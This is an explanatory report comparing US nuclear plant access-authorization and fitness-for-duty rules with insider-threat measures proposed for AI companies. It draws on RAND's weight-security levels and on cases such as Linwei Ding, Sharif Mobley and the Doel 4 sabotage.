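# Nuclear access authorization and fitness-for-duty programs as models for personnel security at AI companies

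## Insider threats at AI companies and the proposal to borrow from nuclear programs

Personnel security covers how an organization decides whom to trust with access and how it notices when someone no longer deserves that trust. US nuclear power plants do this under detailed federal rules. Under 10 CFR 73.56, the company that holds a plant's license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must judge a person trustworthy and reliable before that person may enter the plant's sensitive areas without an escort. A second set of rules, 10 CFR Part 26, covers fitness for duty, which concerns impairment from drugs, alcohol, fatigue or other causes.

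Companies that build the most advanced AI models also face insider threats, the risk that someone with authorized access will use it, willingly or not, to steal, leak or sabotage. Examples include an engineer who sells files and one who plugs in a stranger's USB stick. Nuclear practice is one place to look for ways to address this risk.

The most valuable thing an AI insider could take is a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why a single stolen copy can do lasting damage. The thief avoids the expense of training, for which RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the model requires only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND put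 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer can't recall the stolen copy, and its monitoring and usage limits no longer apply. RAND counted one clear case, and a second debatable one, of a leading model leaking beyond recall. The cases involved Meta and Mistral.

RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. It excludes insiders who corrupt a model, which matters for any comparison with nuclear plants, where sabotage is the main worry.

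### The case of Linwei Ding

One well-documented insider theft at an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese technology company that offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he founded another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

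A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to a year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The United States then sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

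These accounts describe the theft of design information, and none mentions model weights. The case is therefore evidence that insiders at AI companies do steal, but only indirect evidence about the theft of weights that RAND worried about. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet the uploads went on for a year. A trained agent backed by a government would presumably be harder to spot.

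### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six came from national security agencies and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts, and two specialized in insider threats. With only two insider-threat specialists, the interviews are a thin base for the personnel recommendations in particular.

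With these experts' help, the team sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers of the matching class, though RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks of its class. The team also gave each of 38 ways of getting at the weights a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Several of these methods work through a company's own staff. The table gives the scores for bribery and for planting a job candidate. The scores for extortion are the same as those for bribery.

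| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Matching level | Bribery or persuasion | Planted job candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, hobbyist hackers | SL1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | SL2 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | 4 | 1 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in their standard operations | SL4 | 4 | 3 |
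| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent.

RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even when several further steps remain. A 4 for bribery therefore means that a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance of making that kind of progress, not of stealing the weights. The scores also assume an average technology company with only SL1 security and the most capable attacker in each class. A well-defended AI company should therefore do better than the table suggests against a single attempt, though many attempts would raise the odds that one succeeds. The scores are a rough center of expert opinion, not measured success rates, and RAND notes that opinions on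 human intelligence operations varied widely. The ordering is probably more reliable than the percentages. Bribery becomes a serious option at a lower level of attacker capability than planting a job candidate does, because a planted candidate takes years of preparation.

Bribery scores high partly because a recruiter can lie. RAND points out that the recruiter need not admit to working for a foreign state and can fit the story to the target's beliefs. The recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI progress is too fast about a scheme to slow it down, or pay another employee to try a "demo product" without that employee ever suspecting a bribe. RAND's historical examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. The Cubans had recruited her through her opposition to US policy in Central America. The intelligence community vets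 its staff heavily, so her case counts against relying on vetting alone.

### Personnel measures, level by level

At SL1, RAND asks for little more than basic security training for new employees. SL2 adds periodic mandatory training and drills in which the security team sends staff fake phishing messages. Neither level is meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at SL2.

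A real insider program begins at SL3. The company runs background checks on all employees and puts those with access to the weights, or to any sensitive system, through "extensive screening" every six months. RAND leaves the content of that screening mostly to existing US government guides. The company also trains staff to recognize and report suspicious behavior. In support of this training, RAND cites a Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken information out of their organizations. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed concerning behavior, or changes in behavior, before the arrest. This is a reason to train colleagues to report, but a company can't use the figure to estimate false alarms because it doesn't measure how many innocent employees behave in equally concerning ways.

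SL3 also caps the number of people with each kind of access:

- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out.
- At most 50 may work with the weights directly, on a computer or network with no outside connections.
- At most 20 may make copies of the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a key executive.

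Arithmetic based on RAND's figures shows why the number of people with access matters even with technical limits in place. RAND suggests that a researcher with output-limited access might get a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model, and fifty people pooling their quotas would need 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is no more than a tenth of its full size, because a compressed or partial copy may still work well. Extracting a tenth of the model would take one person about eight years and fifty people two months.

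At SL4, RAND recommends two tiers of insider program. The first, for everyone with access to internal resources such as the network or the codebase, is on the level of the US National Insider Threat Policy, which the government requires of those who handle classified data. The second, for people with direct access to the weights, is "commensurate with the U.S. Personnel Reliability Program" and includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests of employees. RAND concedes that it is unclear how well such tests predict misconduct, but says that at least some forms deter it.

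At SL5, anyone working with the system, whatever their authorization, must have another trusted and authorized person present. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material also receive physical protection to make threats and extortion harder.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

In the upper tier of SL4, RAND's personnel measures borrow from the military's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which certifies people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND's note there cites Department of Defense Manual 5210.42, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*. The PRP is separate from the NRC's rules for civilian power plants, which RAND mentions as examples of sites that attackers have breached. The case for copying the NRC's programs therefore needs support from sources other than RAND.

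The PRP starts with certification. A certifying official, usually a commander or someone the commander designates, decides whether a person may take up a post involving nuclear weapons. The official considers a background investigation, the person's service record, a medical evaluation, an interview and the person's competence at the job.

After certification, people are evaluated continually for as long as they hold the post. Supervisors and colleagues watch for changes in behavior or performance, medical staff report anything that might affect reliability, and members must report their own problems. If doubts arise about someone, the official can immediately suspend them from nuclear duties. Suspension is meant to be easy to use and carries no finding of fault. A course of strong painkillers or a family crisis can be enough, and the person returns when the problem has passed. If the official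 concludes that the person no longer meets the standard, the person is decertified and removed from the program.

A security clearance settles only whether the government will trust someone with classified information. PRP members also go through a security investigation, but the program also assesses whether a person is currently fit and steady enough for the work, so a suspended member can keep a clearance. The NRC's civilian programs, like the PRP, monitor people after they are hired. At a power plant, however, a reviewing official employed by the licensee makes the decision under federal regulation, outside any military chain of command. An AI company is also a private employer, which is one reason to examine the civilian rules even though RAND pointed to the military ones.

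### Where the experts disagreed, and where companies stand

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put serious effort into reducing it, but they disagreed about how far to go. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless the company aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. SL3's caps of 100, 50 and 20 fall between these positions. RAND suggests a technical way to ease the conflict. If most researchers can work through an interface that never gives them the weights, fewer of them need direct access.

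The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would protect against every class of attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that the experts expected to do substantial harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and estimates of both the harm and the benefits varied widely. Closer monitoring of colleagues and a ban on working alone are plausibly among these measures, though RAND does not report the disagreement for each measure.

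Outsiders can't easily tell what level AI companies have reached on this scale by late 2026. RAND offered its levels for calibration and explicitly not as a standard or compliance regime, so companies receive no certificate for reaching one. Companies also have good reason to keep the details of their defenses private. RAND's own remarks on the state of the field date from mid-2024. Many of its experts then understood that organizations had already put many of the lower-level measures in place, but common research tools still fell short of SL3 because they gave users full access to the weights. RAND also judged SL5 to be out of reach. Because the industry changes quickly, these two-year-old remarks are poor evidence that any company's security is good or bad today.

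## How reactor workers are screened before they get access

US reactors had a record of insider damage well before the NRC wrote a rule on trustworthiness. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites an NRC study that counted 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 operating reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980. Insiders were suspected in most of them.

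The NRC first issued 10 CFR 73.56 in 1991, according to its *Access Authorization Programs*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency advised licensees to be more alert about whom they let in, then issued binding orders in February 2002 and January 2003. At least one gap seems to have closed around then. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Al-Qaida suspect from NJ worked at 6 nuke plants*, a spokesman for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, said that before 2003 workers could get temporary access before their screening was complete. In 2009 the NRC rewrote the rule and gave licensees until March 31, 2010 to comply. That version, with a few later amendments, is still in force.

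### The standard and who must meet it

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires "high assurance" that people with access are trustworthy and reliable enough to pose no unreasonable risk to the public or to national security, including the risk of radiological sabotage. The regulation doesn't define "high assurance" numerically, so a licensee can't prove compliance with a success rate. In practice, the licensee mostly has to show that it made the required checks and reached a reasonable judgment.

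The rule applies to anyone who will go unescorted into a plant's protected area or into the vital areas inside it, which house equipment important for nuclear safety. It also applies to armed guards and others who help defend the plant, and to the reviewing officials who decide on access. Finally, it covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means, whether on site or remotely, so some of the people covered may never visit the plant. People with this electronic access are the closest match to AI company staff, who mostly reach model weights through a network.

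### One applicant's path through the checks

Suppose a licensee wants to hire Ana Keller, who has never worked at a nuclear plant, to secure its computer networks. Screening can't start until she signs a consent form. The licensee must warn her in writing that refusing consent or falsifying her history is sufficient cause for denying her access. She can withdraw her consent at any time, but doing so ends her application, and other licensees will be able to see that she withdrew.

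Keller then discloses her personal history, including any earlier denial of access at another plant. The licensee confirms that her social security number is hers and, when her fingerprint results arrive, compares them with the identity she claimed. If she were a foreign national, it would also validate her immigration status.

The employment check goes back three years. For the most recent year, the licensee must contact every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, it contacts the employer the applicant says she worked for longest in each calendar month. It asks why she left and whether the employer would rehire her. The licensee must also establish what she did while unemployed. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the licensee records this and finds another source.

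Many former employers confirm the dates of a job but refuse to discuss performance for fear of lawsuits, according to industry and NRC staff interviewed for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010). The licensee may then rely on a co-worker, or even a pay stub. A pay stub shows that Keller held the job, but not whether she was honest in it. The auditors also noted that the history questionnaires used at the time did not require applicants to disclose foreign travel.

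Next the licensee evaluates Keller's full credit history, partly to look for signs of identity fraud. It also interviews references about her reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. The references can't be close family members or live in her household.

The criminal check falls under a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.57. Congress required fingerprinting for access to nuclear plants in section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which is the rule's legal basis. The licensee sends Keller's fingerprints to the NRC, which passes them to the FBI and returns the results. According to FindLaw's text of the rule, the licensee may not deny her access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissal, or one more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. It also may not use the record to infringe her First Amendment rights or to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex or age.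 Before a final decision against her, it must show her the record and give her at least 10 days to begin a challenge.

Keller also takes a standardized psychological test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets a threshold for each of the test's scales in advance, and a score that raises concern leads to a clinical interview. People whose jobs are critical to safe and secure operation have an interview whatever their scores. They include reactor operators, armed officers, managers who grant access, and people who secure plant networks, such as Keller. Finally, she takes a drug and alcohol test and passes an exam on behavioral observation.

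All of this goes to the reviewing official, who may not grant access until all the required information has been collected and evaluated, but can deny it sooner if something disqualifying turns up. The findings are good for only 30 days, so a plant can't screen people far in advance. The regulation has no points system for combining a bad debt, a lukewarm reference and a clean criminal record. The official has to weigh them, and two officials could reasonably disagree about the same applicant.

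### Safeguards around the decision

Even with access to the plant, Keller can enter a vital area without an escort only if Keller is on that area's list. Each list may include only people who still need to go there for their work, and a manager who directs that work must update and re-approve it at least every 31 days. An engineer who changes projects should therefore lose access within about a month, even if nobody doubts the engineer's honesty.

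If one plant denies a person access, another licensee may not let that person in, even with an escort, unless the person first completes the full initial screening there. If a licensee finds new adverse information about someone who currently holds access elsewhere, it must tell the reviewing officials there the same day. These rules stop a rejected applicant from simply trying the next plant, which matters because the industry depends on temporary workers who move between plants for maintenance.

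Licensees share these records through a common database, but in 2010 NRC inspectors couldn't query it themselves. One inspector described looking over an employee's shoulder while the employee retrieved the records. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended giving inspectors direct access, partly so that they could look for trends before a visit and rely less on data that licensees had chosen.

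The people who run the screening must be vetted too. Checks on outside screeners who collect background information cover their identity, local criminal record, credit, reputation and three years of employment. Those who evaluate the files, including the psychologists, must meet a fuller standard, close to the one for plant workers. Bunn and Sagan's account of Robert Hanssen shows why this vetting matters. Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence official who spied for Russia, could search the bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation.

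If the official turns Keller down, the licensee must tell her why. She can correct the information, add to it and ask for an impartial and independent review, but she has no access during the review. The reviewers are independent of the original decision, but they are still part of the company's management. If a check is late through no fault of the applicant and the licensee has to suspend the person's access, it must not report the suspension as a denial. It must also clear the suspension from the person's record once the check is complete and shows no problems.

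Licensees must also audit the whole program about every 24 months, and about every 12 months for contractors who work off site or without daily supervision. The auditors can't report to the people who run the program. They can check whether someone really called Keller's former employers, but it is much harder for them to find out how many dangerous people got through the screening, because people who never act, or who act without being caught, can't be counted.

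### Why most people a screen flags are innocent

Because a denial affects a worker's prospects across the industry, a false alarm can seriously harm that worker. False alarms are also hard to avoid when real threats are rare. The following figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, since nobody knows the true numbers for nuclear plants or AI companies.

Suppose that 5 of an organization's 5,000 staff are real threats. A screen that catches 80 percent of threats and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 4 of the 5 threats and about 250 of the other 4,995 people. Fewer than 2 percent of the roughly 254 people flagged would be threats. An employer who fired everyone flagged would dismiss more than 60 innocent people for each threat removed, and would still have one threat on the staff.

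The screen is still useful. About 1 in 4,750 of the employees it clears is a threat, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all employees. The people it flags could be given a second, different check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 3 threats and 12 or 13 innocent people would fail both. Roughly one in five of the people who failed both would be a real threat, but nearly two of the original five threats would have been missed. Real checks probably do worse, because their mistakes overlap. A messy divorce, for example, might hurt someone's credit, references and test scores all at once.

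For most workers, the psychological part of the NRC's process has two stages. Applicants take a test, and those with worrying scores are interviewed by a professional rather than rejected on the score alone. An AI company that used the test without the interview would have no interview to correct the test's false alarms.

### People who change after they are hired

The example also favors screening by assuming that all five threats already exist on the day of the check. If three of the five became threats only after they were hired, a screen at entry would catch fewer than two on average and still raise about 250 false alarms.

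Bunn and Sagan give reasons to think this happens often. They argue that background checks miss many signs of trouble, and that even an employee who was completely trustworthy when hired can become a threat. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, was a trusted, longtime employee. In a study they cite of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 92 percent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion, a dispute or a firing, and checks made before hiring can't detect anger about events that happen later.

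Coercion is even harder to screen for. In a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland, thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help them take £26 million. They targeted two because opening the vault required both. Good character offers little protection against coercion, since a loving parent may be easier to coerce than a bad one.

Bunn and Sagan picked their cases to teach from failure, so the cases don't show how often screening succeeds. They leave out people whom a background check turned away or deterred from applying. Bunn and Sagan conclude that organizations should screen and monitor staff, but also have defenses that would work if a trusted employee turned out to be a thief.

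### Sharif Mobley

The best-known test of the US program is the case of Sharif Mobley, an American laborer who worked with unescorted access at six nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, he spent 76 weeks at the neighboring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey and two to four weeks at each of the others. Bunn and Sagan write that he did not have access to vital areas.

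Yemeni authorities arrested Mobley in March 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. The common description of him as a nuclear worker who joined militants is disputed. A statement carried by Common Dreams (2014), which quotes his lawyer, said Yemen had dropped all the initial terrorism charges. A court in Sanaa later sentenced him to 10 years for killing a guard during an escape attempt. Reuters reported that he and his family denied any ties to militants, but a judicial source quoted in Firstpost's *Yemen court sentences US national to 10 years in prison* said the conviction also covered links with al-Qaeda.

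There is firmer evidence that warning signs were missed. While working at one plant, Mobley told colleagues that they were brothers in the union, "but if a Holy War comes, look out." He called non-Muslims infidels, and someone saw a website showing a mushroom cloud on his personal computer. The inspector general found that a worker who had known Mobley since 2002 knew all this, but that it came to light only when the industry investigated after the arrest. Others noticed nothing, and a union manager told reporters that Mobley was "very well-mannered".

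Better screening before Mobley got access may not have helped. NRC managers said they had no evidence that he had been radicalized before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek. If they were right, there was no radicalization for the earlier background checks to detect. He also got his access before the 2009 rewrite, so the case doesn't directly test the current rule. The failure was mostly that colleagues didn't report his remarks, which is partly understandable. Believing that one's own religion is the only true faith is not a sign of danger, and a co-worker could have taken the remark about holy war for a bad joke.

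The NRC Office of the Inspector General blacked out much of the audit that followed, including two of its three recommendations, but lists all three on its website. Besides the database access, the office recommended training workers to notice behavior associated with possible terrorist intent and setting formal procedures for checking names with the government's Terrorist Screening Center, including how often to do so.

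### The sabotage at Doel 4

On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve by hand at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium and drained the main turbine's lubricating oil. About 65,000 liters ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The saboteur turned the valve's sign so that it still read "closed". The turbine seized, and the damage and lost production cost nearly 140 million euros, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported ten years later. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor was unharmed.

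The police never found out who sabotaged the Doel plant. Access rights were not closely tailored to each employee, and that part of the plant had too few cameras, so too many people could have reached the valve. The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* reported that prosecutors were still appealing to the public with a composite portrait of a suspect more than five years later. The authorities closed the case in 2022.

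Investigators considered terrorism, though a worker with a grudge was also a possibility. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that they learned a former Doel employee had died fighting earlier in 2014. That raises doubts about how well the plant knew its staff, but it isn't evidence about who opened the valve. Because the culprit hasn't been identified, nobody can say whether a better background check would have kept the saboteur out.

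Belgium has its own regulations, so Doel is not a failure of the NRC's program. But it does show a second use for tight access lists, giving investigators a short list of suspects after an incident. The NRC's 31-day lists would help with this only in vital areas, which might not include a turbine outside the nuclear part of a US plant.

In December 2014 the Belgian regulator required stronger access controls, more cameras and a rule against being alone in certain areas, according to a Harvard report quoted by PBS. These measures limit what an employee can do unseen, even if the original vetting was wrong. The regulator's later guidance for nuclear operators, *Aftercare Guidelines* (De Laet, 2024), calls screening "only a snapshot" and advises operators to keep assessing employees' reliability throughout their careers.

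## How reactor workers are observed and tested after they get access

US nuclear plants keep checking workers after the first screening. Ana Keller, the network security specialist in the earlier example, keeps her access only while she stays in a program of observation, reviews and repeat checks. 10 CFR Part 26 adds drug and alcohol tests and, for some jobs, limits on working hours. In June 2026 the NRC proposed loosening several of these rules.

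### Observation by colleagues and supervisors

Under behavioral observation, everyone with access watches everyone else for worrying behavior. Before Keller gets access, she must pass an exam on recognizing behavior that could endanger the plant or the public, including signs that someone might commit sabotage. If she fails, she retrains and tries again. About every 12 months, she takes a refresher course or passes the exam again. The Code of Federal Regulations allows training by lecture, video, computer course or required reading, so two plants could meet the rule with training of very different quality.

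Keller must then report any questionable behavior she sees in others covered by the program. She can tell the reviewing official, her supervisor or another manager named in the plant's procedures. A supervisor who receives a report must promptly pass it on, even if they are short of staff and would prefer to let the matter drop.

The reviewing official must then reassess the colleague's access and decide what the reassessment should include. If the official has reason to doubt the colleague's trustworthiness or reliability, the colleague loses access during the inquiry. If the inquiry ends in a denial, the colleague can ask for the information it was based on, but the plant may withhold the name of the person who supplied it. That gives Keller some protection, though in a small team the colleague could probably guess who it was.

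Keller also has to report her own arrests, charges and convictions, along with anything else that requires a court appearance or could lead to jail or a court order, except parking and speeding tickets. The reviewing official must evaluate the circumstances the same day and decide again whether she should have access. If the official suspends her access and later restores it, other plants generally can't require her to disclose the suspension, so she has less to lose by reporting honestly. The regulation does not expressly give the same protection to someone whose access was suspended after a colleague's report.

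Each year Keller's supervisor reviews her behavior, trustworthiness and reliability. A supervisor who hasn't seen enough of her to form an informed opinion must interview her. Supervisors could easily see too little of someone who works remotely.

The licensee also repeats some of the original checks. For most workers, it must update the criminal history and re-evaluate the credit history within five years of the last check. For critical jobs, including Keller's, the limit is three years, and a new psychological assessment is due within five years. If any of these checks is overdue, Keller loses access until it is complete. She also loses access if she spends more than 30 days in a row outside an approved program, for example on a long leave when nobody observes her.

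### What colleagues notice and what they report

The Defense Department study that RAND cites also suggests a limit to observation. Others had noticed concerning behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases, so even if every observer had spoken up, employers would have had no such warning in the other 60 percent or so. Some witnesses may also have found the behavior concerning only in hindsight.

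Observation works even less well when the observers are involved in the misconduct. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen after investigating a drug ring at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The airmen belonged to the force that guarded the base's nuclear missiles, and some of them had used LSD off duty. Investigators discovered the ring after one member slipped up on social media. It is unclear whether the airmen were certified under the PRP, and guarding missiles doesn't by itself show that they were, so the case shouldn't be counted as a failure of that program. It does show that people in sensitive nuclear jobs can keep each other's misconduct secret, since anyone who reports a friend may also expose themselves.

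### When plants test for drugs and alcohol

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2008) requires tests on five occasions:

- Before a person gets access.
- For cause, when someone's behavior, physical condition or credible information suggests substance abuse.
- After an event in which a worker's error may have contributed to a serious injury, a radiation exposure or release above the legal limits, or a substantial loss of plant safety.
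- As follow-up, to check that someone with a past problem is staying off drugs or alcohol.
- At random and without warning.

Each year, plants must conduct at least half as many random tests as there are people in the program. They must select people at least weekly, give everyone an equal chance of being picked, and collect samples at unpredictable times, including nights, weekends and holidays. Someone who has just been tested can be picked again immediately.

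The minimum drug panel covers marijuana, cocaine, opioids, amphetamines (including MDMA) and PCP. It doesn't include LSD, but a plant can add other controlled drugs. Workers may not drink alcohol during the five hours before a scheduled shift or while on duty.

A positive laboratory result doesn't automatically count as a violation. A medical review officer reviews it first to protect innocent people, as the psychological interview does. The officer is a physician who has passed an exam in reviewing drug tests and has no financial interest in the laboratory. The officer looks for an innocent explanation, such as a prescription, and normally gives the worker a chance to discuss the result before telling the employer. For morphine and codeine, the officer usually also needs clinical evidence of illegal use.

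### Penalties and help

Part 26 sets minimum penalties, and licensees may impose harsher ones.

| Violation | Minimum loss of access |
|---|---|
| First confirmed positive test | 14 days |
| Second confirmed positive test | 5 years |
| Using, selling or possessing illegal drugs, or drinking, on site or on duty | 5 years |
| Resigning before the penalty for a first positive test | 5 years |
| Any further drug or alcohol violation after a 5-year denial | Permanent |
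| Cheating on a test or refusing to take one | Permanent |

A first offender may be away for much longer than 14 days. Before returning, the person must pass new drug and alcohol tests, and a substance abuse expert must find them fit for work and plan their treatment and follow-up tests. After returning, the person faces unannounced tests at least once a quarter for three years and must pass at least 15 of them.

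The rules are also meant to encourage people to seek help early. Each plant must run an employee assistance program that offers confidential assessment, short-term counseling and referrals. The plant can't require program staff to routinely name people who come forward on their own, but the staff must tell management if someone poses an immediate hazard. Plants don't have to offer this help to contractors' employees, even though they test positive more often than the plants' own staff.

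Someone can also be unfit for duty without having done anything wrong. If a qualified professional finds no conclusive evidence of a violation but has a significant concern about impairment, the worker must stop the work in question, and the plant may not punish the worker. Illness, grief or a new medication could cause such a concern. Workers who expect no punishment have less reason to hide a problem.

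### How likely random testing is to catch a regular user

Suppose a worker uses a drug once a week and each use stays detectable for three days. On a random day, the chance that a test would find the drug is 3/7, or about 43 percent. At the current average of 0.5 random tests per person a year, the worker can expect 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.21, positive tests a year. If the tests fall independently at random, the chance of at least one positive that year is 1 − e^(−0.21), or about 19 percent.

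At 0.25 tests a year, the rate the NRC has proposed for most plant employees, the same calculation gives about 10 percent.

| Assumed pattern of use | 0.5 tests a year | 0.25 tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly use, over one year | 19% | 10% |
| Weekly use, over five years | 66% | 41% |
| Constantly detectable use, over one year | 39% | 22% |

At the current rate, a worker who would fail every test still has about a 61 percent chance of getting through a year without being randomly tested. Random testing is therefore a slow way to find any one user. It works better against a habit that lasts for years, and it may deter people who don't want to risk their job. The calculation ignores the chance that a colleague notices something and prompts a for-cause test, and it assumes that the worker doesn't cheat.

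### What the testing data show

The Code of Federal Regulations requires licensees to send the NRC their testing data every year, but recent industry totals are hard to find. The NRC's *Performance Reports* page, last updated in September 2020, lists annual summaries only up to 2015. NRC staff gave draft totals for 2018 in slides published by SAMHSA (2019), the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health. Plants tested 145,798 people that year, and 1,185 of them, or 0.81 percent, tested positive or refused a test. The rate was 0.28 percent for the plants' own employees and 1.06 percent for contractors.

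Tests before access caught almost 70 percent of the violators that plants identified. Random tests caught about 18 percent, or roughly 210 people across the industry. Most identified violators were therefore applicants who didn't yet have access, or people seeking to return.

The NRC (2026) says that identified attempts to cheat make up about 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year. Most involve someone behind the privacy screen trying to submit urine that isn't their own, such as a synthetic product. The share is surprisingly large, because people lose access permanently for cheating but for as little as 14 days for a first positive test. Some people who cheat may have failed a test before, or may expect their employer to fire them for a positive result anyway.

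These numbers can't show how many users the plants miss. A worker who cheats successfully is recorded as a negative test, and so is a weekly user tested after the drug has cleared. PNNL, a national laboratory, studied data from 2016 to 2019 for the NRC and developed ways to compare programs by measures such as their random testing rates and the rates of violations found in pre-access and random testing. These comparisons can reveal that one plant differs from the others, but not whether the difference comes from more drug use or better detection. A low positive rate also doesn't show that a workforce is honest, because a sober employee can still steal or commit sabotage.

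### Limits on working hours

Part 26 treats fatigue as a form of impairment. It limits the hours of people whose mistakes could quickly affect safety or security, including guards and those who operate or maintain important equipment. They may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. They must normally have 10 hours off between shifts and a 34-hour break in every nine days. Plants must also either guarantee a minimum number of days off or keep average hours to no more than 54 a week, measured over up to six weeks. These last requirements are looser during maintenance shutdowns.

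A plant can waive these limits only if the shift manager for operations or security, or a senior site manager, decides that a waiver is necessary for safety or security. A supervisor must also assess the worker face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins. According to the NRC, plants have used few waivers, and the number has fallen since the requirements began in 2009. This is good evidence that plants can operate within the limits, but weaker evidence that their workers are alert, since time off doesn't guarantee sleep.

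The hour limits would not cover Keller. She can declare herself too tired to work safely, and the plant must have a procedure for handling that. But if she spent two days responding to a network intrusion, the rule would not require her to stop after a set number of hours.

### The NRC's June 2026 proposal

President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations, including by cutting unnecessary burdens from its security rules. The resulting proposal would lower the random testing rate from 50 to 25 percent a year for most of the plants' own employees. Contractors would stay at 50 percent, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. Licensed reactor operators, security personnel, staff who run the fitness-for-duty program and supervisors of important safety or security work would also stay at 50 percent.

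The NRC bases the cut on about 35 years of data, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees. That difference is a reasonable basis for concentrating tests on contractors, but it is weaker evidence that halving the tests would do no harm, because employees had their low positive rates while being tested at the higher rate. If the tests deter drug use, use might rise once they become rarer. The proposal would also treat Keller's job inconsistently. The access rules class people who secure plant networks as critical and require more frequent re-checks for them, but the proposal does not include them among the employees who would keep the 50 percent rate.

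Plants could also make testing more effective by using oral-fluid tests on every occasion. Currently, they can use them only when someone must watch the sample being given. Substituting a sample would be much harder, because a collector can watch a person give saliva without a privacy screen. If tests were harder to cheat, plants might catch as many drug users with fewer tests. The NRC's figures can't show whether this is true, because they cover only identified attempts to cheat and nobody knows how many attempts succeed.

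Fitness-for-duty refresher training would move from every year to every two years. On the access side, the proposal would make these changes:

- The standard of "high assurance" would become "reasonable assurance". The NRC says the two are functionally equivalent.
- Plants would stop repeating credit checks, which the NRC says add little once someone has access.
- Supervisors who see a worker often enough to judge them would no longer have to do an annual review.
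- Plants that join a government monitoring service could repeat some checks less often. One such service, the FBI's Rap Back, sends automatic notice of new criminal activity.
- Plants would audit their own access programs every three years instead of every two, and contractors' programs every two years instead of every year.

The monitoring service is probably the most useful of these. A plant could learn of an arrest soon after it happened, even if the worker hid it, rather than at a check up to five years later. Dropping the credit check is harder to assess. The NRC argues that criminal checks and behavioral observation identify problems better than credit checks do, but a person can fall deeply into debt without breaking the law or behaving strangely at work.

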